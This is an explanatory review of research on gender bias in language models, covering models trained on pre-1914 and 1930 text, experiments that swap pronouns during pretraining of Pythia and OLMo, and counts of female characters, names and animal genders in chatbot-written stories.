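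The TypewriterLM team was stricter. They accepted an answer into the fine-tuning data only if all its words, apart from common function words, came from a passage published before 1914. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, but not the answers. One version of the data also contains 30 longer dialogues. In half, the assistant's lines are speeches from the British Parliament between 1853 and 1864, when every member was a man. The other half come from catechisms and from literary dialogues by writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The parliamentary dialogues are only 15 of 1,030 examples, so their effect may be slight, but they show that post-training can easily give an assistant male speakers to imitate, even without novels.

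The style of a period seems to survive post-training fairly well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. One score is how often a model assigns a higher probability to a genuine historical answer than to several false or anachronistic ones. On fill-in questions, the base version of talkie-1930 scored 39.5% and the conversational version 37.4%. On questions that ask for a short passage from a particular social perspective, they scored 24.9% and 23.8%. Accuracy on knowledge and inference questions fell much further, from 44.0% to 25.1%.

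A model with the same architecture as talkie-1930 but trained on modern web pages scored only 18.2% on the fill-in questions and 13.6% on the short passages. Pretraining text can therefore clearly affect a model's finished chat version. But these tests measure how well a model fits a period, not how it treats men and women.

### Gender in the historical models

Neither Levine and colleagues' report on talkie-1930 nor the article on TypewriterLM includes a test of gender bias, and no one seems to have published a measurement of whether either model makes an unnamed doctor a man. Levine and colleagues do warn that talkie-1930 reflects the values of its sources and may offend users. The article on *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model of Classical Chinese, contains a similar warning that mentions views on gender. These warnings are plausible, but they don't show how strong the models' views are or which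 texts those views came from.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a gender test. The researchers adapted 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys and put them to talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5. One was adapted from a 1936 survey question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her. Each model had to say whether this was good, bad or neither, and give a reason. The researchers then asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to predict one model's answers and to chat with it.

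In the experiment, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest, using a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 after conversations with talkie-1930, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 after conversations with GPT-5.5. Many participants asked talkie-1930 about women's rights, and some pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but contradicted this in its judgements about particular groups.

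That contradiction is worth measuring, but not with these conversations, because participants chose their own questions, often the ones on which they expected the past to look worst. The researchers also kept only one answer per question from each model for the prediction game. They generally preferred the position the model took most often, but the answer also had to be short, coherent and possible to guess. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating talkie-1930 as a typical person from 1930, because literate and well-connected people wrote most of the text that survives.

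### Separating novels from other old text

Even a thorough gender test of talkie-1930 would show little about the effect of fiction, because the model's training text includes newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions as well as books. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Harvard Library books on 20 subjects, including law, science, philosophy and literature, but the article doesn't give the share of the text that is fiction. The only source the researchers label literary supplies 0.06% of the training text. Men wrote most of the period's nonfiction, so if TypewriterLM made every doctor a man, medical textbooks would be at least as good an explanation as novels.

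The version of talkie trained on web pages doesn't solve this problem either. It is a good control for the model's size and design, but its training text differs from the historical collection in date, subject and type. A cleaner comparison would be between a model trained on a historical library and one trained on the same library with its novels replaced by an equal amount of other text. The library for a third model could keep only the novels by women. A university could afford small models of this kind at the price of GPT-1914.

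Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small model on fiction alone. They used 37 novels, about 7.6 million tokens in all, by ten women including Jane Austen, the Brontës and George Eliot. The model writes recognisable period dialogue that soon stops making sense. It had no post-training, so it has no assistant persona.

To see how the model represented the novels' themes, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate units. They gave the model 665 short prompts, such as "The girl" and "His wife", labelled with 11 concepts that included male, female, marriage and class, and looked for units that responded more often to prompts with a given concept. They found 523 such units across the model's eight layers, and "male" was the best match for 74 of them. Gender and kinship were the most stable themes.

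The result shows that a model can form distinct representations of gender from novels alone, but not that women's novels produce different representations from men's. Mahran and Simbeck chose these novelists partly because their books share an interest in gender roles and marriage, so one would expect gender to be a prominent theme. A matching model trained on Dickens, Thackeray and Trollope might have as many units for "male", or more. The prompts test whether the model distinguishes men from women, not which gender it would assign to an unnamed doctor.

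## Experiments that change pronouns in pretraining text

Changing only the pronouns in pretraining text, such as "he" to "she", isolates their effect better than training models on bestsellers from the 1950s or the 2010s, which differ in many other ways. Two groups have changed pronouns in part of the pretraining text of open models, and in both cases the models became less likely to match jobs with the stereotypical gender.

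### Rerunning part of pretraining

Most evidence on how training text affects gender bias is correlational. Thaler and colleagues, for instance, showed only that an OLMo model's writing followed the gender balance of occupations in its training text. The pronouns may well be the cause, but text about nurses probably differs from text about carpenters in other ways, such as the names in it, and a model could have learned its assumptions from any of these differences.

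*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) avoided this problem by repeating a stretch of pretraining with different pronouns. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar et al., 2025) later turned this into a general method, which works roughly as follows.

1. Take a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining, along with the record that the training program uses to set the size of its next adjustments.
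2. Find the text that the model trained on next, and edit it.
3. Resume training on the edited text, in the original order and with the original settings.
4. Compare the result with a copy that trained on the same stretch unedited.

The two copies of the model have the same training up to the checkpoint, and afterwards their training differs only in the pronoun edits. If their behavior then differs by more than chance would explain, the edits caused the difference. The method works only when developers publish the training text, its order and the checkpoints, as they did for Pythia and OLMo.

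Nadkarni and colleagues got different results from repeated runs on exactly the same text, which they attribute to how training spreads its calculations across many processors. They also picked exam-style questions that a model had learned to answer by a certain checkpoint, then repeated the training without any edits. The new copies answered only 78% to 90% of those questions correctly. To separate the effect of the edits from chance, a fair test needs several runs with the edits and several without. Their gender experiment used three of each.

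### Feminine pronouns at the end of training

Pythia is a family of models that the research group EleutherAI and its collaborators trained on the Pile, all on the same text in the same order. Biderman and colleagues took four of these models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens, or 7%, of the training text. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried a longer stretch of 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

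These versions of Pythia went through the deduplicated Pile about one and a half times, so they had already seen the edited documents once with the original pronouns. This makes an effect from the last 7% of training more impressive.

One of the two bias tests was WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. Biderman and colleagues adapted it into multiple-choice questions. In their example, the model has to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian" in "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were". The score is the share of questions that the model answers stereotypically, and 50% is supposed to mean no bias.

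The edits lowered this score at every model size. The largest model's score fell below 50%, meaning it chose the counter-stereotypical pronoun more often than the stereotypical one.

The score is harder to interpret than it looks, because the edits also taught the models that "her" is much more common than "him". Suppose that half the questions are about typically male jobs and half about typically female ones. Call the share of "her" answers *m* for the male jobs and *f* for the female jobs. Then

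score = ½ × (1 − *m*) + ½ × *f* = ½ + ½ × (*f* − *m*)

A model that answered "her" to everything would have *m* = *f* = 1 and score 50%, the same as a model with no gender preference. Part of the improvement could therefore be a general switch to "her". That can't explain the largest model's result, because it scored below 50%, which requires more "her" answers for movers than for librarians. A possible reason is that the edits changed text about typically male jobs more, since it had more masculine pronouns to replace.

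The other test, CrowS-Pairs, uses pairs of sentences that differ in how stereotyped they are, and counts how often the model assigns the more stereotyped one a higher probability. The edits also reduced this bias at every model size, especially in the larger models, which were more biased before the edits. The models did only slightly worse on LAMBADA, which tests how well they predict words from a longer passage, so the drop in bias was not simply a result of general damage to the models.

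The experiment seems to include only one training run for each combination of model and amount of edited text. Biderman and colleagues also note that the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and leave open whether the bias itself was changing or the test was unreliable.

### Changing pronouns near stereotyped jobs

Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower edit in their experiments with OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, changing pronouns only in documents that mention an occupation on which the model had shown bias. Their version of WinoBias has 783 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun's gender, and the model has to say which of two people the pronoun refers to.

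One of the sentences is "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The pronoun should refer to the developer, who is objecting to the designer's work. Most developers in the United States are men, so this version is counter-stereotyped and the version with "he" is stereotyped. Bias is the model's accuracy on stereotyped sentences minus its accuracy on counter-stereotyped ones. The model can get each version right or wrong, so there are four possible results for this pair.

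| Answer for "he" | Answer for "she" | Stereotyped sentence | Counter-stereotyped sentence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Right (1) | Right (1) | 0 |
| Developer | Designer | Right (1) | Wrong (0) | 1 |
| Designer | Designer | Wrong (0) | Wrong (0) | 0 |
| Designer | Developer | Wrong (0) | Right (1) | −1 |

This measure avoids the main problem with the Pythia score. The pronoun is already in the sentence, so a general preference for "she" doesn't improve the score. But a bias of zero can still come from two wrong answers, and a fall in bias may mean that the model got better at the "she" sentences, worse at the "he" sentences, or both.

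The researchers kept only the pairs in the second row, where the model was right about the stereotyped sentence and wrong about the other. They treated typically male and typically female jobs separately, changing all the masculine pronouns in the matching documents to feminine ones for the male jobs and doing the reverse for the female jobs. They then retrained the 1B model for 500 steps and the 7B model for 150, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters.

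| Model | Jobs | Sentence pairs | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Typically male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1B | Typically female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7B | Typically male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7B | Typically female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Bias fell in all four cases, even though the edits changed less than 1% of the tokens. Nadkarni and colleagues plot the reductions but don't give exact numbers. The reduction was larger in the 1B model, which was also more biased. The 7B results are less precise because, with 18 pairs, one changed answer moves the score by 5.6 percentage points.

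Some of the bias survived the edits. Nadkarni and colleagues describe their interventions as only partially effective and do not think they target the only cause. In their experiments on factual knowledge, the replaced text also did not fully explain the model's accuracy. When they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always guessing the most common answer.

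One likely reason for the remaining gender bias is that the models had already trained on earlier, unedited text. Another is that the edits were crude. In a document about a developer called David, the program would change "he" to "she" but keep the name. It also changed every pronoun of the relevant gender in the document, including those that referred to other people.

### Bias that changes when the text does not

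Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, found that two models trained on the same text can have different gender biases, and that these biases keep fluctuating during training. This suggests that the biases depend on more than how often each pronoun appears near each job. The study covered BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, using 923 professions. At each checkpoint, Tang and Jiang had the model fill the gap in sentences like "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she".

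This ratio kept changing in the second half of RoBERTa's training, long after the model's general performance had levelled off. It typically varied by 21% to 95% of its average, depending on the profession. Scores for individual professions also varied between five copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets a model's starting values and the order of its text), with a correlation of only about 0.6.

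Tang and Jiang also report that the fluctuations were almost unrelated to how often a profession appears in the training text. This finding is less convincing. They say they counted professions in BookCorpus, the self-published e-books that BERT trained on, but they took the counts from Google's collection of books published between 1700 and 2000. The counts also measure how often a text mentions nurses, not how often it calls them "she".

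*Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in a model of the type that chatbots use. The researchers tested checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on a version of WinoBias rewritten as questions with the answers "male", "female" and "not specified". After about 80,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model became noticeably better and more confident when the right answer was "male" than when it was "female". Its training data, the Pile, was in random order, so the mix of pronouns should have been about the same before and after that point.

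Stopping there would have nearly closed the gap between "male" and "female" and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%. The stereotype score that Biderman and colleagues used barely reflects the change. Patel and colleagues also found that the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more likely than the 160-million one to pick a gender, usually male, when the sentence did not give one. A model that predicts text better is therefore not necessarily less likely to fill in details the text leaves open.

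Some of this variation may come from the tests. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, changing only the random seed. Between about steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words, in much the same way across copies. Bias scores varied a lot between copies, which the researchers suspect is because the tests were small and poorly written.

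The largest study of the question, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested more than 780 checkpoints for many kinds of bias and points towards stability. In OLMo 2 1B, overall bias rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly level. From about step 2,000, the models also preferred stereotyped sentences more strongly when their words often occurred together in the training text, which supports the frequency account.

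The two findings are compatible because an average over hundreds of sentences can stay steady while the results for individual sentences vary. Yahia and colleagues found that across ten copies of one Pythia model, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by only 3.9 percentage points, while the score for the part about physical appearance varied by 19.4. A chat model's assumption about one unnamed surgeon could therefore depend partly on chance differences between training runs, even if its average lean towards men does not.

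A model's training objective also affects which pronouns it uses, even when the training text is the same. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares two types of model trained on identical data, one that fills in missing words and one that predicts the next word. The models that fill in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. In both types, larger models used more female pronouns.

### Sentences without gendered words

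Models can prefer "he" even when a sentence contains no job title. Of the 28 models that Belem and colleagues tested, 22 preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the same sentence with "she's". The models also consistently favoured the male versions of WinoBias sentences after the researchers removed sentences with strongly gendered words.

These results may look like evidence against a frequency account, but they are compatible with one in which the overall number of pronouns matters as well as the words around them. Belem and colleagues scored each word *w* for its association with the two pronouns:

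score(*w*) = log [P(*w*, she) / (P(*w*) × P(she))] − log [P(*w*, he) / (P(*w*) × P(he))]

If a word is perfectly neutral, the score is zero, and the equation reduces to

P(*w*, he) / P(*w*, she) = P(he) / P(she)

A "neutral" word still appears near "he" three times as often as near "she" if "he" is three times as common overall, roughly the ratio Tan and Celis found in web pages. Belem and colleagues counted a model as biased if it gave one version of a sentence more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. A model that faithfully reproduced text with a three-to-one ratio would often fail this test. Belem and colleagues expected a faithful model to have no preference, which would be true only if the two pronouns were equally common.

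This explanation also fits the fact that stricter filtering made little difference. The strictest filter removed about three-quarters of the WinoBias sentences, yet the models were hardly more neutral on the rest. The explanation doesn't account for the disagreement between models trained on broadly similar text.

If overall frequency matters, fiction could have more influence here than on assumptions about jobs, because novels use pronouns heavily. The influence might well favour women, since "she" makes up a larger share of pronouns in BookCorpus than in the other collections Tan and Celis counted.

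### From pronouns to fiction and personas

In both pronoun experiments, the researchers edited any document that contained the target words, not only fiction. The Pile and OLMo 2's training text also include web pages, academic writing and much else. An edit limited to fiction would be much smaller than the one in Pythia. If creative writing supplies about 8.5% of the "he" and "she" sentences in ordinary web text, as a rough estimate suggests, changing only those would alter about a twelfth as many sentences.

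WinoBias is also a poor test of the influence of novels, because it covers only occupations, which novels seldom mention in the same sentence as "he" or "she". A model could learn a lot from novels about how men and women talk without much change in its WinoBias score.

Swapping pronouns changes only a small part of what makes a character male or female. If every "he" in a Western became "she", the hero would still be called Jack, grin without warmth and put things in her pockets. A model might learn from the edited book that women can be gunfighters, or only that pronouns are unreliable. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about character space or the author's gender, because differences in either would also affect the names, descriptions and plot.

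Timing may have made the effects look larger than they would be in ordinary training. Both groups tested their models as soon as training on the edited text ended. The OLMo 2 edits also came very early, within the first 1% of pretraining for the 1B model, and nobody continued pretraining to the end to see whether the effect lasted. Novels are normally scattered throughout pretraining, with much other text after them.

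The tests also don't directly measure personas. Working out whom "she" refers to is a reading task, which can reveal a default assumption at most. It doesn't show which characters a model would invent or how it would sound to a user.

Neither group post-trained its edited models. There is some reason to think the effect would survive post-training. For example, pretraining on favourable text about AI still affected models after identical post-training. Yahia and colleagues provide more specific evidence. They scrambled a model's internal representation of the word for a person or group, which weakened its stereotyped preference, and then restored pieces of the original activity. Activity from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training seems to leave the internal basis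 of these stereotypes largely in place.

Post-training can still change other gendered behaviour a lot. Gadhia and colleagues measured a large shift in OLMo 3 towards writing unnamed workers as women during post-training. A shift that large could easily hide the effect of changing pronouns in a few novels, unless researchers gave the models trained on edited and unedited novels exactly the same post-training.

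Researchers could test the fiction hypothesis more directly by editing only the novels and short stories, changing names and titles along with pronouns to keep each character consistent. For comparison, they would train another model on text with the same number of changes made to nonfiction instead. After identical post-training, they could ask both models for stories and advice, and have people who didn't know which model wrote each reply rate how masculine or feminine it sounded.

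## How many women appear in the stories that models write

When chat models write stories about people at work, most of the main characters are women, even in many jobs held mostly by men, but the models hardly ever make talking animals female. Neither result is close to the pattern in novels, where women have had roughly 30% to 40% of the character space. These counts come closer to measuring a persona than asking a model whom "she" refers to, because the model has to invent someone, but they still describe characters in stories rather than the assistant.

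### Ten chat models and 106 occupations

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten chat models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation. Each model wrote 7,950 openings, 75 for each of 106 occupations. Every request began a new conversation so that one story couldn't influence the next.

The prompt asked for the character's full name, and a program then inferred the gender from the name. The researchers preferred names to pronouns because some stories had several characters and others had a first-person narrator. They checked 3,000 stories by hand and found that the program was right 98.8% of the time.

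About 65% to 80% of the main characters were women, depending on the model. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men were for only 5. In every model, the median occupation was less than 20% male, compared with 47% in US labour statistics. The average share of men was higher than the median because a few occupations were heavily male. In the stories, lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women, although people rate these jobs as neutral or slightly male.

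### The order of the jobs

Chen and colleagues also ranked the 106 occupations from most female to most male in each model's stories. They compared these rankings with one based on the labour statistics and one based on a 2003 study in which people rated how strongly they associated each job with men or women.

Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same job nearer the male end. Ignoring ties,

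tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, 0 when they agree on the order of half the pairs of occupations, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. The 106 occupations form 5,565 pairs. The proportion of pairs on which the rankings agree is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.70 means they agree on 85% of pairs.

Tau depends only on the order of the occupations, so it can stay high while the share of women changes a lot. Suppose nurses, lawyers and carpenters are 10%, 60% and 95% male in one set of stories and 0%, 15% and 70% male in another. The average share of men falls from 55% to 28%, but all three pairs of occupations keep their order, so tau is 1.

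| Model | Men's share compared with labour statistics (percentage points) | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −14 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −17 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −18 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | −19 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −20 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
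| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −23 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −28 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

All ten models wrote fewer men than the labour statistics would predict, yet most of them ranked the jobs much as people do. Even for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the lowest tau, the ranking matched the human ratings on about 73% of pairs of jobs.

Every model's ranking was closer to people's ratings than to the labour statistics. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models reflect perceptions of jobs more than the real workforce. That may be right, but some of the difference may arise because the labour statistics are cruder. Occupations that share a figure can't be ranked against each other, and the statistics put writers and authors, for example, in one category, while the people in the 2003 study rated the two jobs separately.

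### An earlier version of ChatGPT

A smaller study, Spillner's *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had already found much the same thing in GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT. For each of 66 professions, Spillner asked the model about 30 times for a story about a day in the life of someone in that job. People associate half of the professions with women and half with men. In a sample of 27 stories per profession, 1,171 main characters were women, 609 were men, and two, both computer programmers, had no clear gender or were nonbinary.

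The surplus of women came entirely from the typically male professions. In 28 of the 33 typically female professions, every main character was a woman, so the stories exaggerated the stereotype. Women were also the main characters in about a third of the stories about typically male professions, but their share varied widely by profession. They made up 97% of the doctors and at least 80% of the lawyers, dentists, astronauts and research scientists. Pilots, professors and chefs were split almost evenly, while butchers, carpenters and bartenders stayed male.

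Spillner noticed that the professions that changed tended to have high status and to feature often in books and films. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of model-generated personas for 41 occupations, also found many more women in high-status professions than in reality. It points out that such a difference isn't harmful in itself, and that some people might see it as aspirational.

Spillner suggests two causes. Workers who rated ChatGPT's answers during post-training may have corrected the best-known stereotypes, such as the male doctor, and overlooked others, such as the male butcher. Alternatively, ChatGPT's stories may follow trends in short fiction published online. If women doctors and lawyers are common in recent online stories, fiction in pretraining could have contributed to the surplus of women. Nobody has counted the doctors in those online stories, and OpenAI doesn't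 publish its training data, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

### Was it post-training?

Chen and colleagues favour post-training as an explanation. They support it with a comparison to stories they collected from GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, before companies routinely trained models to be assistants. Men were the protagonists in 82% of those stories.

This fits their explanation, but GPT-2 XL differs from the chat models in other ways. It trained on much less text, all of it older, and it is a base model, so it can't follow instructions. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Gemma 2 2B is only slightly larger than GPT-2 XL and still wrote mostly women.

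GPT-2 XL's mostly male protagonists are also weak evidence about the effect of novels, because OpenAI trained the model on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not on a collection of books. In the sample of this text that Tan and Celis examined, about 24% of the sentences with "he" or "she" contained "she", which isn't far from the 18% of GPT-2 XL's protagonists who weren't men. Ordinary web text may therefore be enough to make a model write mostly male characters.

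A better test compares a chat model with the base model it came from. Two studies of OLMo models did this, and both found more women after post-training. In the first, by Thaler and colleagues, the change varied greatly by type of work. They report how far each sector's stories were from an even split between men and women. Based on those figures, women's share in architecture and engineering rose from about 12% in the base model to 70% in the final chat version, but in construction it rose only from about 7% to 27%. These percentages are rough conversions of averages, but they resemble Spillner's contrast between scientists and carpenters.

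Thaler and colleagues also examined the pairs of preferred and rejected answers used to train the final version. Male words outnumbered female ones in both, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Training steers the model away from the rejected answers, so it could keep shifting towards women even though both sets contain more male words.

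In the OLMo 3 study by Gadhia and colleagues, the odds of a female character roughly tripled between the base model and the final version. Occupation mattered far more, with the odds that a secretary was a woman over a thousand times the odds for a carpenter. A university education doubled the odds of a female character. The statistical model assumes that post-training multiplies the odds equally for every job, so it can't show whether the jobs' ranking by share of women changed. The separate results for each occupation are better evidence that the ranking mostly stayed the same.

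Both studies used different prompt wording for the base model and the chat versions, so neither comparison is exact. In the OLMo 3 study, most of the increase appears between the base model and the first chat version, which is also where the wording changes. The prompts for all the versions also asked for missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity", which might lead a chat model to make its characters more diverse. Giving the base and chat models the same unfinished story to continue would remove the difference in wording.

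The OLMo 3 base model also wrote more women than expected from the labour statistics, while GPT-2 XL almost certainly did not. So a model doesn't necessarily write mostly men before post-training. One possible reason for the difference is that recent web pages include text by earlier chatbots, and pretraining on it could pass on their tendency to favour female characters.

Even among chat models, the surplus of women depends on the task. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models invent people based only on answers to a personality test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 produced mostly women, two Llama models produced mostly men, and 29% of GPT-4o's people were nonbinary. One of those Llama models, Llama 3.2 3B, had written mostly women for Chen and colleagues. Asking for a story about a worker seems to bring out a tendency to write women that the same model doesn't show in every task.

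### Elias, Mara and Elara

Post-training also changes the names of characters in model-written stories in a way that is hard to predict from the training text. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four chat models, using only short requests such as "Write a story." A character called Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Half of the stories had a lighthouse. At least one of 11 words, including these three names and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of them.

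The researchers then searched for the names in human writing and in the training data of OLMo, the only one of the four models whose developers publish that data. The table shows how often each name occurs per million words.

| Text | Elias | Mara | Elara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 5,200 | 1,221 |
| 2,700 published books, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
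| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 21.7 | 108 |

Elias is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the published books. The names are more frequent in the post-training data than in the other human-made or web collections, but still rare compared with the models' output. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. The share of stories with at least one of these words grows from 3.0% in the first stage of post-training to 8.0% in the second and 10.9% in the last.

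Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content. Many of the other post-training stories are fan fiction or contain adult material, so a story about a lighthouse keeper may be one of the safer examples left to imitate. They present this as speculation and did not test it. Other researchers blame human raters' preference for familiar text. That could explain why the plots are so similar, but probably not the name Elara, which is hardly familiar to readers of published novels.

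These results make it harder to infer what a chat model's stories contain from what novels contain. If models reproduced the frequencies in their training text, Elara would almost never appear. A few thousand post-training stories seem to have influenced characters' names more than millions of earlier documents did. They could have influenced characters' gender similarly, although Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure it. The three most common names they found don't suggest a large surplus of either men or women, since Elias appears in nearly as many stories as Mara and Elara combined.

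*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider range of models. In the study, 20 models wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each based on five small pictures or the words for them. When the models were given no instructions about names, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average.

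Their main measure is the probability that two named characters, picked at random from a model's stories, share a name. If name *i* occurs *c*ᵢ times among *N* characters, this is

sum of *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

If three characters out of ten are called Elara and the other seven all have different names, the result is (3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 6.7%. The average for the real stories was 7.3%.

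Parents' preferences don't explain which names the models favour. Leo was the only name in the top five for both stories and births in the same country. It accounted for 16.6% of the characters in French stories but only 0.7% of French births.

Asking the models to avoid clichéd names made no clear difference. Banning each model's 20 favourite names reduced the share of the top name to 8%, but new favourites replaced them, such as Hemlock in Gemma 3. In English stories, the share of names that real people have also fell, from 52% to 20%. A more elaborate method, which had the model propose several sets of names and rejected the overused ones, reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not report the characters' gender either.

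Models reuse names, so it is risky to treat each story as an independent data point about gender. If a model calls most of its lawyers Elara, 75 stories about lawyers provide far fewer than 75 independent data points. A small change in training that replaced Elara with Elias could turn a mostly female occupation into a mostly male one. This may partly explain why so many occupations in both the Chen and Spillner studies were almost entirely one gender.

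### Bears, birds and cats

The numbers are very different for stories about animals. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six chat models the middle of a story, in which an animal says it must go to the river, a farm, a kitchen or a store, and asked for up to three more sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt didn't indicate its gender.

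A program identified which pronouns referred to the animal in each of the 23,800 stories. The animal was "he" in 40.6% of them and "she" in 2.2%. The rest used "it" or repeated "the bear". A manual check suggests that 2.2% may be slightly too high, because the program was wrong about roughly a fifth of the stories it labelled feminine.

The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) reports two earlier sets of results on how people treat animal characters. The first is a survey of about 300 picture books, roughly 30 per decade since 1950 plus some older ones, chosen mainly by current popularity on the book website Goodreads. The journalists recorded the words the text used for each animal and ignored clothes such as bow ties. In the second, 1,327 people completed nearly the same river story as the models. They were mostly readers of the website who volunteered, and more were women than men.

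| Source | "She" | "He" | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Female share of animals with a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture books | 31.3% | 66.1% | 2.6% | 32% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.9% | 46.7% | 25% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 5% |
| All six models, river stories only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% | 8% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 10% |
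| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% | 1% |

The picture-book figures leave out animals with neither a pronoun nor a gendered title, so the books' low neutral share isn't comparable with the other shares. Avoiding pronouns is also much easier for three sentences than for a whole book.

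Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but they compare people's river stories with model stories from all four settings. In river stories alone, the models were a little under five times less likely to do so, and they also wrote fewer male animals than people did. The lack of female animals is still striking, and the models can't simply be copying popular picture books, in which nearly a third of the gendered animals are female.

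The models differed more in how often they gave the animal a gender than in how rarely they made it female. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, wrote far more males than GPT-4o. The kitchen setting, which the researchers thought might suggest a female character, had fewer females than the river setting. Changing how much randomness the models used had little effect.

Models and people both made cats female most often, followed by rabbits, dogs and bears. The models' figures were about 7% for cats (GeekWire, 2026), 1.3% for rabbits, 0.6% for dogs and 0.2% for bears. Birds were an exception. They are among the few animals that are more often female in picture books, but the models gave them no gender in 96% of stories. Writers of nonfiction usually call a bird "it", so encyclopedias and news articles may explain this result better than children's literature does.

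### The argument over neutrality

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutral language as a safeguard against gender bias. They argue that it makes the bias worse in fiction, because female characters disappear while many male ones remain. A parent who uses a chatbot to write bedtime stories would find many animals without a gender, many males and almost no females. The researchers would prefer post-training that spreads characters more evenly across genders and leaves room for ambiguity.

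Gender-neutral writing also did little to represent nonbinary characters. The models almost always wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name, and only two of their stories used "they" for a single character, compared with about 3% of the stories people wrote. GeekWire quotes Finkley as saying that the models erased "all non-masculine identities", not just female ones.

Readers may also turn a neutral animal into a male one. The Pudding cites a 1987 study by DeLoache, Cassidy and Carpenter of how mothers label neutral animals in picture books. Its title begins "The Three Bears Are All Boys". If people still label neutral animals as male, a child may hear about a male bear even when the text gives the bear no pronoun.

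But the prompt doesn't give the animal a gender, and leaving it open is reasonable. Nearly half of the people did so too. "It" is also ordinary English for an animal, though it can make a talking bear sound like an object.

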